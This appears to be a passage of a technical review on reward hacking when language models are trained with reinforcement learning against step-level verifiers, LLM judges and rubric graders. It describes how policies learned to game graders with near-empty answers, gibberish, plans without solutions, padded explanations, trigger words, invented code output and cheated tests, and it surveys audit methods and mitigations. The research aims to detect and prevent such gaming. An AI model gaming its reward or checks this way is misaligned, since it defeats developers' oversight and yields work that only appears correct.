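Verifiers can be fooled even when they give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. The general-purpose judges that Zhao and colleagues tested gave one-word verdicts, and some still accepted most near-empty answers. Training a verifier is not enough to protect it either. After Huang and colleagues trained a small generative verifier, it accepted 35.0% of answers with a misleading opening, up from 21.7%. The verifiers that held up best in both studies had been trained to judge answers and also gave their verdicts directly, so either feature could explain the result.

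Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the test conditions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the manipulated answers on average in Huang and colleagues' tests, but 66.8% of the near-empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different prompts and texts.

### Why text that would fool no reader matters

A person would reject a response that was only a colon or a string of connecting words, but in automated training a response may earn a reward before anyone reads it. Because such text can score highly, a policy can raise its reward without getting better at reasoning, provided that training leads it to produce that text.

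In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got high scores for gibberish from a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. The model rates whole responses by how much people would prefer them. The team trained another language model to raise the score, and a program scrambled its output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. In two versions of the experiment, the gibberish scored 33.6 and 43.8 on average, while answers by GPT-5 scored 17.5.

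Random gibberish scored −3.4 on average, so the reward model did not give high scores to strange text in general. The search had to find particular patterns, but it needed only the reward model's scores, which a policy's training also uses. However, an ordinary policy starts from sensible text and has no program scrambling its output, so it is much less likely to reach this kind of gibberish.

Models can reach near-empty answers more easily, because they already begin many solutions with a generic opener. When Li and colleagues trained policies on MATH against a judge they had not trained to reject such text, 5 of 10 runs collapsed into producing outputs, mostly empty, that the judge wrongly accepted. None of the 10 runs collapsed with a judge they had trained to reject it.

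A policy may not exploit a weakness in its verifier. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one small verifier accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, yet a policy trained with it showed no sign of exploiting this. The team suspects the policy was too weak to find the exploit.

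## What happens when a model is trained to please a step-level verifier?

When a policy is trained only on a PRM's scores, the scores tend to keep rising after the policy's accuracy has stalled or begun to fall. In several published runs, the policy ended up writing text that scored well but solved no problems. Training has gone better when part of the reward came from checking answers against known ones, or when the grader gave credit only for parts of a proof that the policy had completed.

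### The training loop

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. GRPO repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier scores the steps of each solution.
3. A rule, such as taking the lowest step score, turns the scores into one reward R for each solution.
4. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an advantage, A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.
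5. The program adjusts the policy so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

The adjusted policy then writes the next group. Unless the developer adds an outcome check, the loop never uses the right answer.

Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong. The verifier gives seven of them a reward of 0.1 and mistakenly gives the eighth 0.9. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.6 and the others get −0.4 each. The policy therefore learns mainly from the verifier's mistake. An outcome check would have given all eight a reward of zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the problem.

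### How a rare false acceptance becomes common

In another invented case, the verifier wrongly accepts the 1% of a policy's attempts that contain a trick, accepts the 0.1% that are correct, and rejects the rest. Each round of training doubles the odds of each accepted kind relative to the rejected attempts.

| Round | Trick | Correct | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
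| 5 | 23.9% | 2.4% | 73.8% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 83.6% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 0.92 |

The reward is nearly perfect, but accuracy is only 8.4%. The model mostly uses the trick because it started out ten times as common as a correct solution, and the verifier rewards both equally.

In this example, the ratio of tricks to correct solutions stays the same. In real training it can change, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when it grows. The paper assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones. If p is the share of solutions that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by half but accuracy falls from 36% to 30%.

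Two effects determine whether q, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, grows. First, accepted errors influence each update in proportion to q. Second, changes that favour correct solutions over rejected ones, such as making all the policy's writing more polished, may favour accepted errors even more. In the simplest case, where the policy can adjust the probability of each kind of solution separately, the condition that Moya and colleagues derive reduces to q > ½. Errors then displace correct solutions only if they already make up most of what the verifier accepts. This is likely on problems that the policy almost never solves.

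Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record alone, because the solutions and verdicts would look the same if every accepted solution were correct. Detecting it requires checking some accepted solutions by other means. In their language-model experiment, a correction based on these checks reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy.

Other work is more reassuring. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with an unreliable verifier and finds that wrong answers die out as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this with verifiers that naturally let some wrong solutions through. During training, the share of false acceptances stayed flat in two of the three families studied and drifted down in the third.

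These results need not conflict with the invented example, because a low false acceptance rate can rise during training if the verifier's errors share a pattern the policy can learn. The reassuring result no longer applies once that rate exceeds the acceptance rate for correct solutions.

### Policies trained on PRM scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the only reward. They tracked accuracy separately.

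With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems, while the policy wrote elaborate but wrong arguments. This PRM estimates the chance that a solution will eventually succeed, so it may give high scores to text that looks as if it is leading to a right answer. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, as the policy collapsed into the empty opening sentence described earlier.

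To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The solutions were to AIME 2025 problems, which the policy had not been trained on.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The team attributes the portion removed to style and the remaining 57% to content.

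Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. A PRM's scores may therefore change little when ordinary text is reworded but still be higher for particular wording once a policy has found it. This comparison is uncertain because the models differ in size.

The 43% is only a rough measure of exploitation. The true share could be higher, because an elaborate wrong argument may still fool the verifier after it is reworded, so gains that survive rewording don't necessarily come from better reasoning. It could also be lower, because rewording itself may have lowered the score, and the team did not check for this by rewording solutions from the untrained policy.

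The low accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because such a small policy could hardly solve AIME problems before training, and even a perfect verifier can reinforce only the correct solutions that the policy happens to write. The experiment had no comparison run with true answers as the reward. But the collapse to one sentence is clearly reward hacking, because the policy stopped attempting the problems.

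Scores and accuracy also diverge on easier problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Before training, the smaller model solved 54% of MATH problems at least once in a group of attempts, so it had correct solutions to learn from. When PRM scores were the only reward, they rose but accuracy barely changed.

Agrawal and colleagues propose using an outcome check when a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, and the PRM only when every attempt fails. They report less reward hacking with this method. The PRM's scores are then useful only if they reflect how far each attempt got before failing.

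### When good steps pay for a bad one

A PRM also lets training credit each step separately. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. *Stop Summation* identifies this sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs and introduces PURE, a method that uses the lowest of these rewards instead. In this invented example, a negative reward means the PRM considers a step wrong.

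| Response | Step rewards | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong solution with a long plan | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| Plan with no solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The wrong solution beats the correct one under the sum because its three planning steps outweigh the error. Under the minimum, good steps cannot make up for the error. But the plan with no solution scores highest under both rules, since neither requires a complete response.

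The rules also assign credit differently within the wrong solution. The sum gives the first planning step a credit of 2.3 and the faulty step −0.4, which teaches the policy to plan more and calculate less. PURE gives −0.6 to the faulty step and every step before it, and zero to the step after it. (In practice, it uses a smooth approximation of this rule.)

The same thing happened with a real wrong solution from the paper. Summing gave the solution's three planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every later step a negative credit. PURE gave all nine steps negative credits, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

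The team's own PRM, trained on PRM800K, scored 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, slightly above the best PRM it was compared with. The failures that followed therefore did not come from an unusually weak verifier.

The team then used the PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With sums, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. With PURE and no known answers, training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 48.3%, the same as a policy trained on known answers alone. (The paper gives 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%.)

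Accuracy then dropped sharply at step 270 while the PRM's scores kept rising, and every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way. A developer who saw only those scores would not have known when to stop training. Arunkumar V instead proposes auditing the verifier before training.

Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that increase came from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. On the other four tests, the policies trained with the PRM alone, known answers alone, and both each averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. So the evidence that a few known answers stabilise training is stronger than the evidence that they improve the final result.

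### How the policies collapsed

*Stop Summation* describes three kinds of reward hacking. In one, caused by summing rewards, the policy planned how to solve problems without solving them. Its response to a trigonometry problem listed seven steps and the identities to use, but never calculated anything.

In another case, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. The PRM treated a blank line as the boundary between steps, and one way of calculating advantages penalised responses with more steps. The policy therefore stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM could judge each response only as a whole and not step by step. One such response gave the length of a triangle's median as √545, when the correct answer was 30.

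In the most common kind of failure, the policy responded with only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without access to later text, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow. The team considers this failure inevitable when current PRMs of this type supply the only reward. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on the Qwen PRM failed in much the same way, so the problem is not specific to one PRM.

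Known answers did not always prevent collapse. Another run with Qwen2.5-7B kept known answers for a tenth of the problems but doubled the PRM's rewards. At step 361, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker marked correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Giving such responses no reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

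### Useful steps without a finished result

A similar failure can occur outside mathematics, with a general-purpose LLM judge instead of a PRM. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn of the work, while fixed checks and a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the result. The team combined the two signals as

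A = A(outcome) + λ × A(process)

where λ is the weight of the process reward. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Overall score | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Process reward, λ fixed | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Process reward, λ reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

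With λ fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model looked at more footage and corrected itself more, but often ran out of budget before delivering an edit. Many of the judge's individual verdicts may have been reasonable, since inspecting footage is useful. But the model could keep earning rewards for useful-looking steps without finishing the task, much like the policy that planned without solving.

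Reducing λ to zero preserved much of the early benefit. Most of the improvement over outcome rewards alone came from the longest task, where the score was 0.293 compared with 0.201. The average on the other three tasks was 0.568 compared with 0.559. The team chose when to reduce λ after seeing where the run with a fixed λ went wrong, so the same schedule may not suit other tasks. The method also needs an outcome reward to train on once λ reaches zero, which proofs usually lack.

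### Steering away from narrow exploits

Developers often try to limit reward hacking with a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model. The penalty can also limit what the policy learns. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues instead penalise steep changes in the reward.

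They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy greatly changes the reward, and that a reward model is more accurate where the reward is flatter. Their method maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours policies that keep their reward when the parameters change slightly.

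In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K with a second copy of the model acting as the judge. The judge saw the reasoning and the true answer and rated correctness from 1 to 5.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 67.8% |
| Rule-based reward, no penalty | 72.9% |

In the runs with a judge and no penalty, policies learned to add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's ratings. In a run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as the hacking began, so a growing gradient might serve as a warning sign.

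The penalty may not work against every exploit. Its mathematical justification assumes continuous outputs rather than text, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour an exploit that occupies a broad, flat region. Some PRM exploits may occupy such regions. When Tiwari and colleagues varied the added text that raised the smaller Skywork PRM's score, the region of high scores around it was 2.2 times as large as the region around random text. But they varied the text, not the policy's parameters, so the result is only suggestive. The penalty has also not been tested here with a judge that lacks the true answer, and step-level verifiers usually lack it.

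### A policy that learned from its grader

Training against a model's judgement can also produce real improvement. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*QED-Nano*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a much larger model whose own training involved checks on its verifier. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-20B grading each proof from 0 to 7 against a rubric for that problem.

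The table shows scores on two sets of informal proof problems and one set of problems with final answers. This ProofBench is unrelated to the formal-proof benchmark from Vals AI.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-ProofBench | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

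Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where imitation accounted for nearly all the improvement. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the best evidence that the model got better at mathematics, because learning to write proofs that a grader scores highly does not by itself make final answers correct.

Gemini 3 Pro marked the two proof benchmarks, while GPT-OSS-20B was the grader used in training. An experienced evaluator on the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini, although Gemini was sometimes too generous. It gave full marks to one proof from a version of the system that makes and refines many attempts. The evaluator gave the same proof zero, having found algebraic errors and large gaps in the computation. Another proof from that version needed a function to be convex when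 it was not. The model calculated the first derivative and called it the second, and the automatic verifier missed the mistake. The evaluator did not compare the proofs with GPT-OSS-20B's marks, so the model could still have learned to exploit that grader to some extent.

### Why did this run succeed?

The rubric probably helped, because it gave points for particular intermediate results and listed claims that earned none, so a harmless opening sentence would score zero. The policy also received a single score for the whole proof, so it could not accumulate reward by adding steps.

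Qu and colleagues' model also had correct proofs to learn from, because they removed problems on which none of the starting model's attempts succeeded. With 16 attempts per problem in training, only 2–3% of problems had no successful proof. In most groups of attempts, then, a flawed proof that fooled the grader competed with a good one. In the AIME experiment, the small policy's flawed solutions rarely had a good one to compete with.

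The grader's marks differed from reference marks by about 1.2 points out of 7, even after the team adjusted for differences in average leniency. A larger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was hardly better. The run also used no KL penalty, so staying close to the starting model does not explain its success.

A rubric does not protect training if the grader applying it is too weak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference graders on 76–82% of judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

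Qu and colleagues did not vary the rubric, the choice of problems and the grader separately, so we don't know how much each helped prevent reward hacking. More training might also have exposed a weakness, since in PURE the policy improved for more than 200 steps before accuracy fell.

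## Can one tell before training whether a verifier will be exploited?

One can predict exploitation to some extent before training. Tests run beforehand have predicted which verifiers a policy would exploit and which weaknesses it would exploit first. These tests covered small policies and kinds of bad text that the testers already knew about, and they did not reliably predict how much damage the exploitation would do.

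### Reasons that a program can check

Arunkumar V tested verifiers on explanations of access rules, which decide whether an AI agent may, for example, send an email or open a file. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials, giving 124,416 possible cases. A gate checks the rules in order and applies the first one that fits. A program can run the gate on every case to find exactly which facts settled a decision.

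Suppose the gate blocks a message because it contains credentials and is going to a public website. If no change to the other eight facts could reverse the decision, and neither of these two facts is enough alone, the pair is a "minimal sufficient reason". A good explanation cites such a reason and nothing else. An explanation's precision P is the share of its cited facts that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and its recall R is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that it cites. True quality is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

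The team then built seven kinds of faulty verifier:

- a sufficiency check, which asks only whether the cited facts are enough to fix the decision
- a recall-only check, which ignores precision
- an outcome check, which looks only for the right decision
- a verifier that misreads at random which facts the explanation cites
- a verifier that cannot tell similar facts apart
- a verifier whose copy of the rules lacks one rule
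- an LLM judge, Claude Haiku, which identifies the cited facts and leaves the scoring to the program

### Selection error

Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two texts whose true quality differs. A tie counts as half an error:

selection error = (W + ½T) / N

Here N is the number of pairs with different true quality, W is the number in which the worse text scores higher, and T is the number of ties. The table applies this to four invented explanations of the blocked message. The last column shows a harsh verifier that halves every true score.

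| Explanation | True quality | Outcome check | Recall only | Half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites both decisive facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cites one decisive fact | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cites all ten facts | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Cites no facts | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Selection error | | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average score minus true quality | | +0.50 | +0.13 | −0.25 |

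The four texts make six pairs. The recall-only verifier ranks four pairs correctly, ties the first text with the third, and wrongly scores citing all ten facts above citing one decisive fact. Counting a tie as half an error, its selection error is (1 + ½)/6, or 0.25. The outcome check ties every pair, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

The last row shows whether a verifier's scores are, on average, above true quality (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic). The half-marks verifier is very pessimistic, but it ranks every pair correctly. In GRPO, halving every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so the policy would learn the same thing as it would from the true scores.

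The team audited the real verifiers using texts written from templates for 60 cases. Some texts were faithful, while others were incomplete, padded, bare, wrong about the decision or full of irrelevant facts. The audit needed no policy, so a developer could run it before training anything.

### What training did

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against each verifier. The exact program also scored every output, but those scores affected training only in the control runs. Before this training, the policy's true quality was 0.731 on rules it had not seen. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

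| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | Steps with no learning signal | True quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency check | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome check | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of facts | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses similar facts | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
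| Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised true quality to an average of 0.871. Under the sufficiency check, the policy learned the padding described earlier, and the verifier scored its explanations 0.940 when their true quality was 0.667. One late explanation, which cited eight facts when only three mattered, scored 1.00 against a true quality of 0.55. The recall-only check failed in the same way, with a final score of 0.974 against a true quality of 0.692.

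A developer monitoring explanation length would have missed the padding. In the first sufficiency run, the average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the word count fell from 65 to 57.

The outcome check failed differently, by giving the policy no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps. Every explanation stated the right decision, so the outputs in nearly every group received identical rewards and had advantages of zero. The policy's true quality ended near where it started.

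A verifier can give badly wrong scores and still be useful. In one run, the verifier that lacked a rule scored the final policy at about 0.46, far below its true quality of 0.840, but it had ranked the explanations well enough to train a good policy.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm, but this is weak evidence for trusting LLM judges generally. It comes from one run, and the judge only had to list the facts an explanation mentioned, which is much easier than deciding whether a step in a proof follows.

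### Why the direction of the errors matters

An optimistic verifier that ranks texts badly gives high rewards to some kind of poor text, and the policy can learn to produce more of it. A pessimistic verifier tends to withhold reward from good text, which wastes some of the training but doesn't push the policy toward any particular kind of poor text.

The direction of a verifier's errors also affects what a developer sees. With the sufficiency check, the verifier's score was high while the policy was getting worse. With the verifier that misread 15% of facts, the final score in the first run was 0.515 while true quality was 0.678, so the policy was better than it appeared.

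Arunkumar V summarises the results with a formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is how far true quality ends below the average of the exact-reward runs, s is selection error, and u is the share of training steps that had any learning signal. The best-fitting β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, about 2.3 times the 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20.

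The recall-only verifier and the one that misread 15% of facts had almost the same selection error and did similar damage. The damage was 0.18 for the first, and 0.19 and 0.22 in the two runs of the second. The optimistic verifier made half as many updates, because half its steps had no learning signal. The ratio therefore does not mean that optimistic verifiers left the policy 2.3 times worse off.

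The contrast was clearer when the team repeated the experiment with different training software. The recall-only verifier caused damage of 0.122, while the verifier that misread 15% of facts caused 0.018 and 0.012. But the sufficiency check caused much less damage than before, between 0.017 and 0.096 across all ten repeat runs, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. In the first of these repeat runs, the original formula predicted damage of 0.311, and the actual figure was 0.084.

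The team tested several possible reasons for the difference, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision, but none explained it. The starting policy mattered in one case. Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage when it started from a weak policy, but the damage was 0.087 when it had more preliminary training, perhaps because a policy needs some skill before it can exploit a verifier.

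All the policies were small, and several of the original results come from single runs. The team also trained on 14 real access policies. The audit gave similar results there, but the task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no verifier did measurable damage. The evidence therefore supports using selection error to identify dangerous verifiers, but not to predict how much harm they will do.

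### Which weakness does a policy find first?

A verifier may have many weaknesses, and a policy can learn only from text it actually produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured both the judge and the policy before training. They called their measure exposure:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

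A pattern's exposure is the expected number of times per training step that training will reward it. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. One pattern makes up 4% of them, and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, so its exposure is 3.1. Another makes up 0.3%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 0.7. The policy should find the first pattern sooner, even though the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

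The team tested 14 patterns, including near-empty answers, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. The judges compared a final answer with a reference and did not check steps. On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The team therefore added them in varying amounts to a short preliminary training stage, so they could change how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing the judge.

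They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only two. In six further runs with just two added patterns, the pattern with the highest exposure was again exploited first every time.

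Acceptance rates still helped predict whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a 97% chance of having a higher exposure than an unexploited one, and a 94% chance of having a higher acceptance rate. The judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict this. One verifier with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in only one.

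Patterns that were rewarded more often were also exploited sooner. By the time a policy began to exploit a pattern, it had usually collected a few hundred rewards for it. At a constant 3.1 rewards per step, a policy would collect 300 in about 97 steps. At 0.7 per step, it would need over 400 steps, but the runs lasted only 300. In practice, the rate rises as training reinforces the pattern.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

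Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere on easy ones, although no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs on either kind. Exposure counts rewards but not how strongly each one affects the policy, and in GRPO that depends on how the rest of the group did. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

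√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The advantage is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of solutions, which was typical for vulnerable judges on hard problems early in training, but 0.7 when it accepts 64%, as on easy problems. An undeserved reward therefore has much more influence when correct solutions are rare, as in the earlier AIME experiment.

Fixing the most exposed weakness may only delay the problem. When Lyu and colleagues made a judge reject the pattern that had taken over in an earlier run, another pattern took over, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure predicted which pattern would take over in three of the four runs that blocked a pattern, but it did not predict later changes. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern replaced the first before training ended because the judge accepted the second more often.

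Some newer judges leave much less to exploit. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the 14 patterns, each on at most 1.5% of problems. The team calculated that exposure would stay below 0.17 but did not test this by training against the judge.

A step-level verifier that checks proofs could be at greater risk than these figures suggest. The policy here had to learn patterns that it almost never wrote naturally, whereas models writing proofs already make unjustified leaps that verifiers often miss. Such errors could have high exposure from the start of training. But they also vary more than a fixed phrase, so they may be harder to reinforce through training, and no experiment here tested this.

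### A low error rate at the start can mislead

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added known faults to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with it. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers in a particular format. Accepting wrong answers with a particular feature could stop progress or make the model lose its ability to do the task, even when the checker accepted few wrong answers at the start.

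One faulty checker accepted answers close to the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so further training could barely increase the reward, and progress stalled. Accuracy did not collapse, because getting close to the correct answer is related to getting it right.

Rewarding a word taught the policy a whole way of responding, and the effect depended on which one it learned. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly sound working, and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the checker accepted "python", the policy wrote out a calculation as code and invented its output, which led to the collapse described earlier.

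Egashira and colleagues conclude that a verifier's average error rate before training cannot show whether it is safe. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near-misses unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them evenly caused only a plateau, despite having a higher error rate.

Other measures may still predict exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy in these experiments tracked how often the policy used the trigger at the start, multiplied by the advantage it gained from doing so. This product is close to Lyu and colleagues' exposure once their results on hard problems are taken into account. However, a developer has to know the trigger to calculate it.

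### Conditions that change during training

The theory developed by Moya and colleagues shows why a favourable result before training may not last. They divide a policy's responses into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. If q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, that share grows when

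(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The two terms in this condition represent the two effects described earlier. The first covers changes that favour correct responses but favour accepted errors even more, and the second covers the influence of errors the verifier already accepts. Both q and the three directions change as the policy learns, so the condition can be false at the start of training and true later.

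In a simple simulation, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses. Accuracy rose throughout training when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong and fell throughout when half were wrong. At 30%, accuracy rose at first and then fell, although the verifier never changed. A short trial run could have ended during the rise and given a misleadingly good result.

### Checking some answers during training

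Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. They instead propose auditing some accepted responses and using any errors found to correct the next update. To do this, they estimate which change in the policy would make accepted errors more likely, remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and move the policy in the opposite direction.

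One test used a toy task in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits with pairs of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and errors earlier. Copying the hint therefore earned full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5% before that training.

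When the team audited every accepted answer, accuracy reached 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. This task was easier than auditing proofs because the audits were always right and any accepted answer could be selected. The team also warns that a correction based on old audits may weaken or even reverse as the policy changes.

Random audits may also be inefficient. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding tasks in which a policy could cheat a test that used few resources, while a test that used more gave the true result. The policies were already cheating in about a quarter of responses at the start. The method first audits the groups with the fewest accepted responses, because an undetected cheating response gets the largest advantage there. In a group of 16, that advantage is 3.75 if the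 cheating response is the only one accepted and 0.97 if eight are accepted.

The penalty for a detected cheat also mattered. If every accepted response in a group is a cheat, giving the cheats the same reward as failures makes all the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues set the reward for a detected cheat as far below the reward for failure as the reward for a pass is above it. In their LeetCode experiment, a pass earned 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. This penalty reverses the advantages in such a group and makes cheating less likely.

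With that penalty and an audit budget of about a third of accepted responses, auditing the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order left 36–52% of responses cheating late in training, even though it used about twice as many audits.

At the start of each run, the team also calculated whether the audit plan left cheating responses with a positive or negative total advantage. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating. The size of the total did not reliably show which plan was better. The method also needs a trustworthy second check, which for informal proofs usually means an expert.

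### Do the three approaches agree?

Arunkumar V and Lyu et al. agree that a verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will be exploited, and that the important question is whether training will favour some kind of wrong text that the policy can reach. They seem to disagree about whether one can judge this from the verifier alone. Arunkumar V could predict the type of failure mainly from the verifier, while Lyu et al. also needed to know what the policy wrote.

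The difference probably comes from how easily each policy could reach the bad behaviour. In Arunkumar V's experiment, the policy was already citing five or six facts at the start, often more than it needed, so it could easily learn that padding raised its reward. The patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment were so rare that a judge's weakness had no effect until the policy learned to produce them. An audit of the verifier can identify which bad behaviours it would reward, but samples from the policy are needed to estimate which of them the policy will learn.

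### Does the audit stay valid?

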